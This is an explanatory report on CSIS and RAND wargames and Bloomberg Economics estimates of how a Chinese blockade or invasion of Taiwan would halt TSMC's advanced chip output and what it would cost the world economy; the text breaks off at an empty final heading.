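# Wargames and Economic Estimates of a Taiwan Blockade or War That Cuts Off TSMC

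## Why the world depends on Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people. China claims it as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which is based there, makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, including nearly all the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. If a war or blockade stopped TSMC's output, its customers could not buy the same chips elsewhere.

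Since 2023 several groups have studied how such a conflict might go and what it would cost. The best known are the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Bloomberg Economics, the research arm of the news company. CSIS has run wargames of an invasion and of a blockade. In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics put the first-year cost of a US-Chinese war over Taiwan at about $10.6 trillion. Results like these depend heavily on which parts of chipmaking stop and for how long.

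### From a design to a data centre

The companies that design the leading AI chips own no chip factories. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, and Google, which develops its own processors (TPUs) with the chip company Broadcom, rely on foundries, which make chips designed by other companies. According to Bloomberg Economics, TSMC earns 70% of global foundry revenue. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Nvidia was about to pass Apple as TSMC's biggest customer.

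TSMC makes chips in fabs, factories that build circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines lay down a film, print a pattern on it with light, and etch away part of it. They repeat these steps many times before the wafer is cut into rectangles called dies. The process can need as many as 300 different inputs and more than 50 classes of precision equipment, according to Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021), who wrote for the Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association. Chipmakers label each generation of the process with a length in nanometres (nm). The number is now more a brand name than a measurement, but a smaller number still means a newer generation. A leading-edge logic chip is a processor from the newest generations, though studies differ on which generations count.

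To become an AI chip, a processor die needs fast memory right beside it, and joining the two is called advanced packaging. According to the electronics trade site I-Connect007, Nvidia's Blackwell chips combine two large processor dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, using a TSMC packaging technique called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The memory comes mostly from South Korea and has to reach Taiwan before the chips can be finished. The chips then go into servers, most of which go to American data centres. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute (the processing power available to train and run models) has ended up in the United States since 2022, and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

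*Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, attributes much of the concentration to money. Fabs cost a great deal and pay back slowly, which put off investors who wanted quick returns, while TSMC had the support of Taiwan's government and could spread its costs over many customers. Leaving TSMC is also hard because, as the business newsletter Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out, a designer needs years to get a chip working on another foundry's process and might end up with a worse chip. TSMC has no capacity to spare either. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that his customers' customers named TSMC's silicon, not electricity, as the bottleneck in building AI data centres.

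### What the 62%, 92% and 97% figures count

Taiwan has only about a fifth of the world's capacity to make chips of all kinds, according to the US International Trade Commission (USITC). The much higher shares in news stories and speeches refer to advanced chips, and they differ from one another because their sources count different things.

The 92% figure originated with Varas and colleagues. A 2024 sequel, *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues), lowered the estimate to 69%, and Bloomberg Economics based its 62% partly on that sequel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the 97% figure at the Davos forum in January 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Less well-known estimates come from the World Trade Organization (WTO), the market researcher TrendForce (as reported by Semiconductor Digest), and *All-In on AI* by the Stimson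 Center, another Washington think tank.

| Share | What it counts | Which chips | Year of data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | Capacity in Taiwan | Below 10 nm | 2019 | Varas and colleagues |
| 69% | Capacity in Taiwan | Logic below 10 nm | 2022 | Varadarajan and colleagues |
| 62% | Capacity in Taiwan | "Cutting-edge" logic | 2024 | Bloomberg Economics |
| 61% | Foundry capacity in Taiwan, 12-inch wafers | 16 nm and below | 2022 | Semiconductor Digest |
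| Well over 85% | TSMC's output | "Most advanced" | 2022 | WTO |
| About 90% | Chips physically made in Taiwan | Most advanced logic, as AI needs | Not stated | Stimson Center |
| 97% | Not stated | "High-end chips", undefined | Remark of January 2026 | Hürriyet Daily News |

Capacity is the number of wafers a fab could process, and output is what it actually produces, so a half-empty production line has as much capacity as a full one. The two can differ widely. In 2022 Taiwan had 69% of the capacity below 10 nm, yet by the WTO's figure TSMC alone made well over 85% of the most advanced chips, though the WTO may count only newer processes as most advanced. The RAND study confuses capacity with output when it cites Varas and colleagues for the statement that TSMC produces 92% of such chips. Their figure was for the capacity of the whole island.

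The 90% figure is probably the best of these for AI chips. The 69% figure gives full weight to the rest of the capacity below 10 nm, which was in South Korea in 2022, even though Nvidia and Google have their main AI processors made at TSMC. The 62% figure suits questions about the wider economy, where phones, laptops and cars matter too, but a model that removes 62% of advanced chips will understate the loss to AI. According to a New York Times article reproduced in World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk*, the 97% figure slightly overstates industry estimates. For packaging, though, even 97% may have been too low, because all of TSMC's CoWoS plants were in Taiwan in autumn 2025.

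### Arizona's AI chips still go back to Taiwan

TSMC has started to build abroad. It has joint ventures in Kumamoto, Japan, and Dresden, Germany, with partners mostly from the car and electronics industries, but its most important foreign site for AI is in Phoenix, Arizona. That plant began mass production of 4 nm chips in early 2025, and Apple said it would buy more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, according to The Hilltop (2026), a student newspaper. The plant has also made Blackwell wafers. NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* lists 3 nm, 2 nm and the still newer A16 process among the technologies planned there. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned American investment to $265 billion, for a total of 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*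 (2026).

Packaging is the weak point of TSMC's production in Arizona. Stratechery noted in January 2026 that chips made there had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, and Tom's Hardware found in mid-2026 that this was still true of every Blackwell die made in Arizona. Amkor, an American packaging company that will work for TSMC under a ten-year agreement, expects to finish its first Arizona factory in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. TSMC says its own Arizona line for CoWoS, an advanced packaging method, will open before 2029. If Taiwan were cut off in 2027, the Phoenix fab could keep making Blackwell dies, but TSMC would have no plant of its own to package them. Some lesser Nvidia chips, such as the RTX Pro 6000, do not need CoWoS and would be easier to finish elsewhere.

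Varadarajan and colleagues forecast that Taiwan's share of logic capacity below 10 nm will fall to 47% by 2032, while the United States, which had none in 2022, will have nearly 30%. The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips before its term ends. Taiwan has called a 40% shift of capacity "impossible".

### How output could stop, and how fast it could restart

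Damage to the fabs would take longest to repair. Many of Taiwan's military targets are close to its industrial centres, and Bloomberg Economics thinks even precise strikes might damage the fabs. Wei says one new fab takes two to three years to build. RAND estimates that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to replace Taiwan's whole output, under optimistic assumptions about tools, permits and workers.

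If the only disruption were that finished chips could not leave the island, the fabs could keep running, and shipments would resume soon after the route reopened. But Bloomberg Economics expects global chip inventories to run out within weeks.

Undamaged fabs can also fall idle if they lack power, materials or engineers. Taiwan imports most of its energy and many of the chemicals and gases its fabs use. Cyberattacks could cut the electricity, and engineers may not want to work under siege. Restarting exports from idle fabs could take months, Bloomberg Economics says, though that is much faster than rebuilding.

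Chip supplies could restart quickly only if exports alone were cut off. That situation seems unlikely to last, because the same ports and airports bring in the fuel and chemicals the factories need.

The West might lose access to Taiwan's fabs even if they kept running normally. If China gained control of an intact industry, Washington might extend its export controls to the island. RAND presented a version of this scenario to American officials and business people in a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based game in which teams respond to an unfolding crisis. The business players mostly wanted to keep buying from Taiwan's companies under Chinese control, while the government players wanted to restrict the trade.

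### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

In a quarantine, China inspects or controls traffic to Taiwan and presents this as law enforcement rather than an act of war. It might announce a new customs authority and send its coast guard to stop selected ships, with the navy waiting nearby. Aircraft might have to declare their cargo or land in China first. Chip exports could continue if Taiwan and the shipping companies complied. Both scenarios in the RAND exercise began with the same quarantine but differed in how Taiwan responded. In one, Taiwan gave in, and the fabs kept working and came under Chinese control. In the other, it resisted, and the supply of the most advanced chips almost disappeared.

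A blockade is the use or threat of force to stop ships and aircraft from reaching or leaving Taiwan. It cuts off the fabs' exports and inputs but does not necessarily damage the fabs themselves. In practice, a blockade is hard to distinguish from a quarantine, because China could begin with customs checks and tighten them step by step.

In an invasion, China would land troops to take the island. Bloomberg Economics expects that China would start with missile strikes and cyberattacks and would also blockade Taiwan, so the chip factories would face physical damage, closed ports and supply shortages at the same time.

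### What the studies can show, and how likely a conflict is

A wargame can show how a fight or crisis might unfold under stated assumptions, which assumptions change the result, and what the players had not thought about. Players in the RAND exercise were surprised by how much depended on Taiwan, and the officials' first reaction was to ask for more analysis of the supply chain. But the designers had ruled out war as an American option, so the exercise could not test whether fighting would have turned out better or worse than the alternatives.

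An economic scenario estimates the cost of a war or blockade, assuming it happens. Bloomberg Economics assumes that both its war and its blockade last a year so that the results are comparable, although it finds a war of a few months plausible and thinks a blockade would end much sooner than a year. Neither wargames nor economic scenarios estimate how likely a war or blockade is. China might attack even if it loses nine out of ten wargames, and an estimated loss of $10 trillion would be the same whether the chance of war was 1% or 30%.

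In their annual threat assessment, published in March by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI (2026)), US intelligence agencies judged that China's leadership had no plan at that time to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had set no date for unification. They also said Chinese officials see an invasion as extremely challenging, with a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervenes. The year 2027 comes up so often because, according to US officials, President Xi Jinping told his armed forces to be ready by then, which doesn't mean he plans to attack.

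Later reports also suggest that an invasion is unlikely in the near term, but that the risk may grow after that. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters story of 1 October, cites current and former officials who consider an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. Their main reasons are that a purge of corrupt officers has set back the Chinese military and that Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. They think the risk will rise if the governing party wins again. *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* (Altman, 2026) reports that on 5 December Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, declined to treat 2027 as a deadline but said that China's confidence was growing.

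Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, a play-money market, stood at 32% at some point after early May 2025. It resolves according to a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens 2022), where the forecast in mid-November 2025 was 10% for 2028. The two forecasts are closer than they look because Manifold's covers a longer period. On another Metaculus question, whether China will "engage in a full-scale blockade" of Taiwan, the forecast for 2030 was 40%, from only 90 forecasters. That is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg Economics, which gives a total blockade a "low probability" over the next five years.

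## The CSIS wargames of an invasion and a blockade

The CSIS wargames assume that China has decided to act against Taiwan and that nobody uses nuclear weapons, and they examine how the fighting would go. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) simulates a Chinese invasion in 2026, played 24 times. *Lights Out?* (2025), by the same three analysts, simulates a Chinese blockade in 2028, played 26 times. The games use only public data so that outsiders can examine their assumptions, which is impossible with the Pentagon's classified games.

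### The rules of the invasion game

Two teams, one playing China and the other the United States and its partners, moved aircraft squadrons and groups of ships around a map of the western Pacific. A second, more detailed map covered the ground fighting on Taiwan. Each turn represented 3.5 days, so a group could play through about three weeks of war in a day. The designers wanted the games to reach three weeks because both sides have only enough of their best missiles for several days of continuous firing.

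Rules decided most of the fights, and umpires stepped in only when players did something unforeseen. The designers based the rules on history where it offered a good parallel. China, for instance, could unload its ships about as fast as the Americans did at Normandy and Okinawa. For modern missile combat, which has few precedents, the designers multiplied together the chances that each weapon would work.

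A Chinese attack on American warships with supersonic missiles shows how this second method works. The designers assumed that 15% of the missiles would fail at launch. The ships fire two interceptors at each of the rest, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, so 9% of these missiles get past both. Jamming and short-range defences stop 70% of those, and a tenth of the remainder miss anyway. About 2% of all the missiles therefore hit a ship (0.85 × 0.09 × 0.30 × 0.90). The designers also allowed for occasional disastrous mistakes, such as a crew reacting too late, which raised the average to 7.4%. Players then rolled a 20-sided die for each salvo of about 25 missiles. In a worked example, 24 bombers fire 96 missiles at three American warships. Only three missiles hit, but they put all three ships out of action.

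Even a 7.4% hit rate may be too low. In real attacks since 1967 on ships that were alert and fought back, 27% of the missiles hit. When the designers raised the hit rate to 25% for both sides, China suffered more, because it had far more ships within range.

The players chose the strategy. In one run, the Chinese team tried to defend its own coast while invading and lost the whole invasion fleet in a single turn. Judging by that run alone would badly underrate China's chances, which is a good reason to play the game many times.

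### China won only when the United States or Japan stayed out

Cancian and colleagues first played a base scenario with the assumptions they thought most likely, then changed some of them.

| Scenario | Runs | What changed | Result | Average losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | Nothing | Two clear Chinese defeats, one stalemate leaning against China | US: 270 aircraft, 17 ships. China: 155 aircraft, 138 ships |
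| Pessimistic | 18 | Far fewer US missiles that can hit ships; in most runs also a late US entry or a slow Taiwanese reaction | No Chinese victory, mostly stalemates | US: 484 aircraft, 14 ships. China: 327 aircraft, 113 ships |
| Optimistic | 1 | Several changes, such as more aircraft shelters in Japan and less skilful Chinese landings | Clear Chinese defeat in about a week | US: 200 aircraft, 8 ships. China: 18 aircraft, 129 ships |
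| Taiwan stands alone | 1 | No outside help | Chinese victory after ten weeks | China: 240 aircraft, 34 ships |
| Ragnarok | 1 | Japan neutral and US bombers unable to do much | Chinese victory | US: 4 carriers, 43 cruisers and destroyers, 15 submarines |

The numbers of runs come from the list at the back of the study. The main text gives 19 pessimistic runs and 2 optimistic ones, which would make 26 in all, and it averages the optimistic losses over two runs. The outcomes it gives for the pessimistic runs cover only 15 of the 18 listed: three clear Chinese defeats, seven stalemates leaning against China, three leaning towards it and two that could have gone either way. These discrepancies don't change the main result. The designers chose which scenarios to play and how often, so two Chinese victories in 24 runs don't mean that China has an 8% chance of success.

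In every run, a bombardment destroys most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours, Chinese ships surround the island, and Chinese troops get ashore. In 21 of the 24 runs, they land in the south, where Taiwan has fewer defenders. In the base scenario, their advance then stalls. American aircraft and submarines, helped by missiles fired from Taiwan's shore, sink about 90% of the large landing ships. This leaves some 30,000 Chinese soldiers holding 7% of the island and dependent on supplies from the air.

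About 3,200 Americans die in the base scenario in roughly three weeks, more than half the number killed in 20 years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan. The study's estimates for the fighting on land and at sea add up to about 10,000 Chinese deaths. In most runs, the United States loses two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large surface ships. It loses the carriers partly because the scenario has Washington send them close to China beforehand as a warning. About 90% of the American, Japanese and Taiwanese aircraft lost are on the ground when Chinese missiles hit them. These figures exclude the South China Sea and cover only the first three or four weeks of a war that might last longer.

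### Four conditions, and how well they hold in 2026

Cancian and colleagues conclude that an invasion would probably fail if four conditions are met: Taiwan must fight, the United States must join within days and with its full strength, US forces must be able to fly combat missions from their bases in Japan, and they must have plenty of long-range missiles that aircraft can fire at ships.

The two runs that China won show why outside help matters. In one, Taiwan fought alone and held out for ten weeks, but China kept bringing in troops and ended up with 165 battalions on the island. In the other, Ragnarok, the United States intervened, but Japan stayed neutral, so U.S. fighters had no usable bases nearby. China destroyed most of the fleet that the United States sent to relieve Taiwan.

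Japan's role is the hardest to predict. In the base scenario, Japan lets American forces fight from its territory but joins the war only if China attacks it. Many Japanese officials think the United States would need permission to fight from Japan, while American officials tend to think they would only have to notify the Japanese government. In the games, American players made Japan's military decisions, so the results may overstate how much Japan would risk.

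In 2022 the designers forecast China's shipping and America's missile stocks for 2026. They gave China 96 large landing ships, 30 of them civilian ferries, and 305 landing craft. That fleet could put about 8,000 soldiers ashore on the first day, compared with 90,000 at Normandy. The little later evidence there is suggests that the shipping forecast was not badly low. In mid-2025 *Lights Out?* noted that China was not buying cheap landing craft in large numbers, as it might before an imminent invasion. The US intelligence agencies' judgement in March 2026 that Chinese officials still see an invasion as extremely challenging also suggests this. Neither piece of evidence is a count of ships, though, and better unloading equipment could matter as much as more ships.

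The missile forecast looks less reliable. It put the US stock at about 450 LRASMs, a long-range anti-ship missile, and 3,650 JASSM-ERs, a similar missile for targets on land. These totals come from spring 2022 budget plans, and the base scenario assumes that the United States could send its entire worldwide stock to the Pacific. Any missiles that US forces have since fired in other wars, or would hold back for them, reduce the number available.

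The base scenario also assumes that the JASSM-ER can hit moving ships to some extent, which was uncertain. China never won any of the 18 pessimistic runs, which all drop that assumption, so the finding doesn't depend on it. A shortage of LRASMs is more worrying, because American players fired all their LRASMs within the first week of every base run, and none of the 24 runs starts with a smaller stock.

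### Why classified games may look worse

Leaks about the Pentagon's own games suggest that China does much better in them than in the CSIS games. Cancian and colleagues offer several explanations as informed guesses. Classified games rely heavily on test data about individual weapons, which can make a landing look quicker than landings have been in practice. Many cover only the first few days, before American reinforcements arrive. Some are stress tests, which the designers make hard for the American side in order to find weaknesses. In others, umpires decide the fights by personal judgement.

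They also argue that classified data can be wrong. Classified Air Force tests projected a 92% hit rate for one air-to-air missile before it went into service in Vietnam, but it hit only 13% of the time in combat. This is a fair reason not to defer to classified results, but it also applies to some of the CSIS numbers, such as the 70% success rate for interceptors, which comes largely from tests and models. The base scenario is generous to Taiwan in other ways too, because it assumes that Taiwan's army reacts at once and that Taiwan and Washington get two weeks of clear warning.

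### How the blockade game worked

Because a blockade, unlike an invasion, can range from mild to violent, the designers gave each side four levels of escalation and combined them in a grid.

| Level | China | Taiwan and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coast guard and militia board and seize merchant ships without opening fire | Taiwan uses force only near its own coast |
| 2 | Submarines and mines attack ships outside Taiwan's waters | Taiwan attacks Chinese forces that interfere with shipping |
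| 3 | Warships and aircraft openly attack merchant ships and their escorts | US forces join the fighting, but only inside the blockade zone |
| 4 | China also strikes Taiwan, US forces and possibly Japan | The United States also strikes outside the zone, including mainland China |

In most runs, each side had to stay at a fixed level of escalation. This restriction is unrealistic, but it shows how each kind of blockade would go and which side would be tempted to escalate. *Lights Out?* counts 21 of these fixed runs. In CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), the transcript of a public event, Matthew Cancian counts 19, which with the five other runs makes 24 rather than the total of 26.

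In the other five runs, known as free play, the teams chose their own levels. They were reluctant to escalate, but most answered what they saw as an escalation with a small one of their own. Two of the five runs ended in general war, with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. Teams in other runs found a way to stop. Five runs are too few to estimate the probability of general war, but they make a blockade look less like a safe alternative to invasion.

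Each turn of the blockade game represented one week. The designers first worked out which merchant ships were willing and able to sail for Taiwan, then how many got past the Chinese forces, and finally how much electricity Taiwan could produce with the fuel those ships carried. The players saw the results and made decisions for the next week. A fixed run could last 20 weeks, while the free-play games covered only five.

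Taiwan's forces could beat a blockade by China's coast guard and militia, but not one by its navy. When China used submarines and mines and the United States stayed out of the fighting, 40% of the ships bound for Taiwan were lost, even though Washington kept sending ammunition. With American forces involved, convoys kept the island supplied in most scenarios, often with huge losses. An airlift would be a poor substitute. Keeping Taiwan's population at bare subsistence would take about 43,000 tons a day, or 860 flights, and the planes could get through only if China chose not to shoot at them.

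### When the lights go out in the fabs

Taiwan imports 97% of its energy. Food was not a problem in the game, but natural gas ran out in about ten days in every scenario. According to CSIS's launch presentation, if nothing gets through, coal runs out in week 9, which cuts electricity to about 20% of normal, enough only for emergency services. Oil lasts until week 26, after which electricity falls to 16%. The summary of *Lights Out?* gives shorter times, with coal running out after 7 weeks and oil after 20.

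Preparation makes a large difference. If Taiwan built up its stocks beforehand, it would still have 80% of its electricity in week 8. If it moved further towards green energy, which in this scenario means more gas and less coal and nuclear power, it would have only 20% by then.

One of the convoy runs, with both sides at level 3, shows what American help might achieve. Commercial ships took their cargo as far as Japan, where crews moved it onto ships owned by Taiwan and the United States. These ships followed Japan's southern islands, staying in Japanese waters as long as they could, then dashed to Taiwan. Electricity fell to 35% of normal in a week when no convoy sailed, but it was back to 100% by the end of the 20 weeks. By then Taiwan and the United States had lost more than a hundred merchant ships, and each side had lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships.

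Fabs run day and night, and even a short power cut can ruin the wafers inside the machines. They would have to close at 20% of normal electricity, though at 35% the government might keep a few of them going, but only by taking power from homes and other industries. Rationing would probably start much earlier than week 9, since the gas would run out within two weeks. A successful convoy campaign would help TSMC because the ships that bring fuel could carry chips out. Even so, TSMC would probably lose several months of normal production, plus the time it takes to restart idle fabs. If China bombed the power grid, as Russia has done in Ukraine, convoys would not be enough to keep the fabs running.

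### What the panel at the launch objected to

Scott Swift, a retired admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, agreed with the game's focus on the military side of a blockade but thought quarantine needed separate games. He suggested that China could justify a quarantine by citing its own laws on making or exporting chips. The game includes boarding by the coast guard but assumes that Taiwan resists, so it offers little insight into a quarantine in which shipping companies comply and the fabs keep exporting on China's terms.

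Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, doubted that other countries would help. She argued that a Chinese takeover of Taiwan would threaten many governments in the region, but a blockade might only force their ships to take a longer route. Australia is far away, and even Japan might stay out, which would be a serious problem for the optimistic convoy run because it needs Japan's ports and territorial waters. She also pointed out that the small, mobile weapons American analysts have urged on Taiwan for years are meant to stop a landing and would do little to break a blockade.

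### No good options for chips

CSIS did not design either game to measure chip production, but the results are bad for chipmaking even when Taiwan does well. Taiwan succeeds in the invasion game if it stays autonomous, whatever happens to its economy. In the base scenario, it does so but is left without electricity or basic services. Chinese teams bombed roads and bridges to slow Taiwan's army, and some Taiwanese players wrecked their own ports and airfields to keep China from using them. Much of the ground fighting would also be in the south, which includes Tainan, where TSMC has some of its most advanced fabs. CSIS notes that losing Taiwan's chips would affect every country.

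Martin and colleagues at RAND started from the chips instead, and concluded from the tabletop exercise described earlier that there were generally "no good short-term options", whether Taiwan gave in or resisted. If the United States supported Taiwan's resistance, the loss of chips could cause economic turbulence for longer than voters would tolerate. If Taiwan gave in, China would control the supply. Making the chips elsewhere would take years, cost more than most players had realised, and probably leave the United States and its allies with lower output in the long run. RAND concluded that whichever side could better withstand the loss of Taiwan's fabs would have the advantage, and recommended that Washington give TSMC incentives to move some production abroad.

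The finding rests on one discussion exercise, without the combat rules or week-by-week model that CSIS used. It also follows largely from the starting conditions, because in 2023 no other fabs could take over Taiwan's work and the designers did not let the American side go to war. Fab capacity elsewhere has improved a little now that TSMC makes advanced chips in Arizona, but the options are not much better as long as its AI chips have to go back to Taiwan for packaging. The CSIS games suggest that going to war would not have saved the chip supply either. American forces could stop an invasion and still leave the fabs without power, and the convoys that did restore electricity took months.

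## Estimates of the cost to the world economy

Bloomberg Economics estimated in February 2026 that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year. That is 9.6% of global GDP, a bigger loss than the 2008 financial crisis or the Covid pandemic caused. A year-long blockade would cost 5.3% of global GDP.

In Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, Taiwan's economy would shrink by 40%, a figure based on losses in other modern wars rather than on modeling. South Korea would lose 23% of its GDP and Japan 14.7%, more than China's 11%, because both rely on the Asian electronics trade and their shipping would suffer badly. The European Union would lose 10.9% and the United States 6.6%.

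The decimals deserve little weight, because the same researchers' February and June figures don't quite match. In June, *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) reported their estimates of the loss as "more than 8 percent" for the world and about 14% for Germany, roughly twice China's. That would mean a Chinese loss of about 7%, well below the 11% reported in February.

### From missing chips to lost GDP

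The calculation starts with the loss of Taiwan's chips, which make up 62% of the world's supply of cutting-edge logic chips and 31% of the supply of less advanced ones. In a war, China would also stop exporting its chips, removing another 32% of the less advanced supply, and chipmakers elsewhere would lose Taiwanese materials and packaging.

Bloomberg Economics then cuts the output of every industry that uses chips in line with its loss of chips. These industries make electronics, electrical equipment, machinery, cars and other vehicles. The cuts reflect what supply chain experts call a golden screw, a part without which a whole production line stops, however cheap the part is.

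The damage then spreads to suppliers, since a carmaker that builds fewer cars buys less metal. The researchers estimate these losses with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other.

A conflict would also stop trade unrelated to chips. In the war scenario, trade between the United States and China ends, and America's allies put tariffs of 50% on China. In the blockade, the tariffs are 50% between the United States and China and 25% between China and the allies. The tariffs stand in for all the other measures governments might take, such as financial sanctions and export bans. The war also reduces the capacity of ports in China, Japan, South Korea and South-East Asia. To find out which goods this would delay, Bloomberg Economics uses a shipping model that estimates how much of the trade between about 200 countries and regions passes through each of 1,380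 ports.

Adding the trade losses to the chip losses would count some of them twice. Suppose a carmaker loses 65% of its output for lack of chips, and the war also cuts it off from 40% of its customers. Some of those customers would have bought cars that it can no longer build anyway. For each industry, the researchers therefore count only the larger of the two shocks. This may understate the loss a little, since some factories that still have chips will have lost their customers.

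Finally, the researchers add a shock to financial markets. They assume a jump in the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing, and estimate its effect on GDP with a statistical model of how past shocks spread between countries. The jump in the war scenario is about as large as the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the jump in the blockade scenario is less than half that size.

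### The blockade figure worked through

The estimated loss from a war is $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of the world economy, which implies a world economy of about $110 trillion. The estimated 5.3% loss from a blockade is therefore about $5.9 trillion.

By coincidence, the industries that use chips directly also account for 5.3% of world output, or almost $6 trillion. The blockade cuts output by 60% in advanced electronics, such as smartphones, and by 30% in the other chip-using industries, such as cars and home electronics. The direct loss must therefore be between 30% and 60% of that 5.3%, or 1.6% to 3.2% of world output.

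The remaining 2.1 to 3.7 percentage points come from the effects on other industries, the tariffs and the fall in financial markets. Bloomberg Economics attributes most of the blockade's cost to the chip shortage and less to trade tensions, so much of the remainder is probably damage that spreads along supply chains. This part of the estimate may be too high, because input-output tables describe who bought what in a normal year (here 2022), and a metal producer that loses orders from carmakers might find some other buyers within a year.

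### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Bloomberg Economics first published these estimates in January 2024. The Jerusalem Post reprinted the main text, and a Bloomberg Economics methodology note gives the assumptions about chips.

| | War, 2024 | War, 2026 | Blockade, 2024 | Blockade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World GDP | −10.2% | −9.6% | −5% | −5.3% |
| China's GDP | −16.7% | −11% | −8.9% | −8.9% |
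| US GDP | −6.7% | −6.6% | −3.3% | −3.2% |
| Taiwan's GDP | −40% | −40% | −12.2% | −12.5% |
| Output of advanced electronics | −85% | −75% outside China | −60% | −60% |
| Output of other chip-using industries | −62% | −65% outside China | −35% | −30% |

China's estimated loss in a war changed the most, most likely because of a new assumption about China's own chips. In its 2024 estimate, Bloomberg Economics treated Chinese chip output as lost, along with output from Japan and South Korea. In the 2026 version, China stops exporting chips but its own factories can still use them. Chinese manufacturers face a chip shortfall of only 30%, while output elsewhere falls by 65% to 75%. Bloomberg Economics also changed how it models trade, which may have contributed. But it made the same change in the blockade scenario, where China keeps exporting chips, and China's estimated loss there stayed at 8.9%.

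Both versions include a worst case for the war in which every chip-using industry stops producing. The estimated loss to the world economy in this case rose from 14% to more than 15%, and Bloomberg Economics doesn't explain why. The increase must come from parts of the model other than the chip-shortage assumptions, because chip-using industries produce nothing in either version and their share of the world economy shrank slightly, from 5.6% to 5.3%. Perhaps it comes from the newer input-output tables (the 2024 estimate used 2018 data) or from the new treatment of trade and shipping.

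### How much output a missing chip costs

Assuming that output falls in proportion to the chips lost is a compromise between two extremes. A carmaker that lost 30% of its chips could lose less than 30% of the value it produces by putting the remaining chips into its most profitable models or redesigning some parts. But in the worst case, every car would contain at least one chip that only Taiwan makes, a literal "golden screw", and the carmaker would have to stop production altogether.

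The 2021 chip shortage is the best real-world evidence of how losing chips affects production. *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, a note by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, reports that car production fell by about 13% on average in Europe, nearly 20% in Germany and more than 25% in Italy. Carmakers couldn't quickly work around even this shortage, which was much milder than the loss of TSMC would be because no major chipmaking country had dropped out of the market. But most production continued, which counts against the worst case. The shortage can't show whether output falls in exact proportion to chip supply, because countries fared so differently and the pandemic was also disrupting factories in other ways.

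A uniform cut may be too crude, judging by the product-level estimates that Bloomberg's industry analysts made for the 2026 report. The analysts expect smartphone sales to fall by as much as 80%, close to the 75% cut in the war scenario. They expect PC revenue to fall by only 30% to 40%, because Intel supplies more than 70% of PC processors and could fill part of the gap. Carmakers get about 18% of their chips from Taiwan, less than the 31% that the model removes before it counts any other wartime losses. These estimates leave out trade embargoes, so the full effect of a war would be larger.

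The model also spreads the shortage evenly across countries outside China, which is unlikely. Leonard describes an exercise in which European officials were confident that their economies could survive a halving of Taiwan's chip exports. Delegates representing Taipei and Washington then told them that the United States would get all the remaining chips, because Taiwan depends on American military support. Such rationing might not change the total cost to the world economy much, but Europe would lose more and the United States less.

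### Duration, sanctions and what the model leaves out

A blockade would probably end well before the year that the estimate assumes, which would reduce the cost, and manufacturers could make up some of the lost production afterwards. They may also have more chips in stock than the few weeks' supply that Bloomberg Economics expects. A confidential industry report found that many of the biggest US technology companies had enough chips for several months, according to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*.

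The length of the fighting may matter less in a war. Rhodium Group's *If China Attacks Taiwan*, a later study with the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, considers an invasion that fails after several months. If such a war destroyed the fabs, the world would lose almost as many chips in the first year as in a war that lasted all twelve months, because rebuilding would take years. Much of the loss would come in later years, which the $10.6 trillion estimate does not include.

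The assumption that America's allies would join in severe sanctions against China also raises the total. If they refused, more trade would continue, but the total might fall only modestly. The model counts only the larger shock in each industry, and in industries that use chips this will often be the chip shortage. CSIS's *Scared Strait*, which describes exercises in which hedge funds, pension funds, banks and multinational companies worked through possible Taiwan crises, also suggests that sanctions matter less than the conflict itself. It concludes that in a war, the reaction of financial markets would do far more damage than financial sanctions, at least in the short term. Some investors would start selling within hours of a collision between Chinese and Taiwanese fighter jets, well before any factory ran short of parts.

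Bloomberg Economics leaves out two things that would make the war more expensive. China would probably ban exports of critical minerals and magnets at once, and many manufacturers outside China depend on them. The war could also cause a crash in AI shares and a slump in AI investment beyond the general market shock in the model. TSMC's 20 largest customers had a combined market value of about $7.4 trillion in early 2024, and two years later the ten largest alone were worth $14 trillion. Yet the estimated American loss in a war hardly changed, and the assumed market shock is no larger than the one after the invasion of Ukraine, which did not threaten the supply of AI chips. The 6.6% figure for the United States is therefore probably too low.

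### Why other estimates are higher or lower

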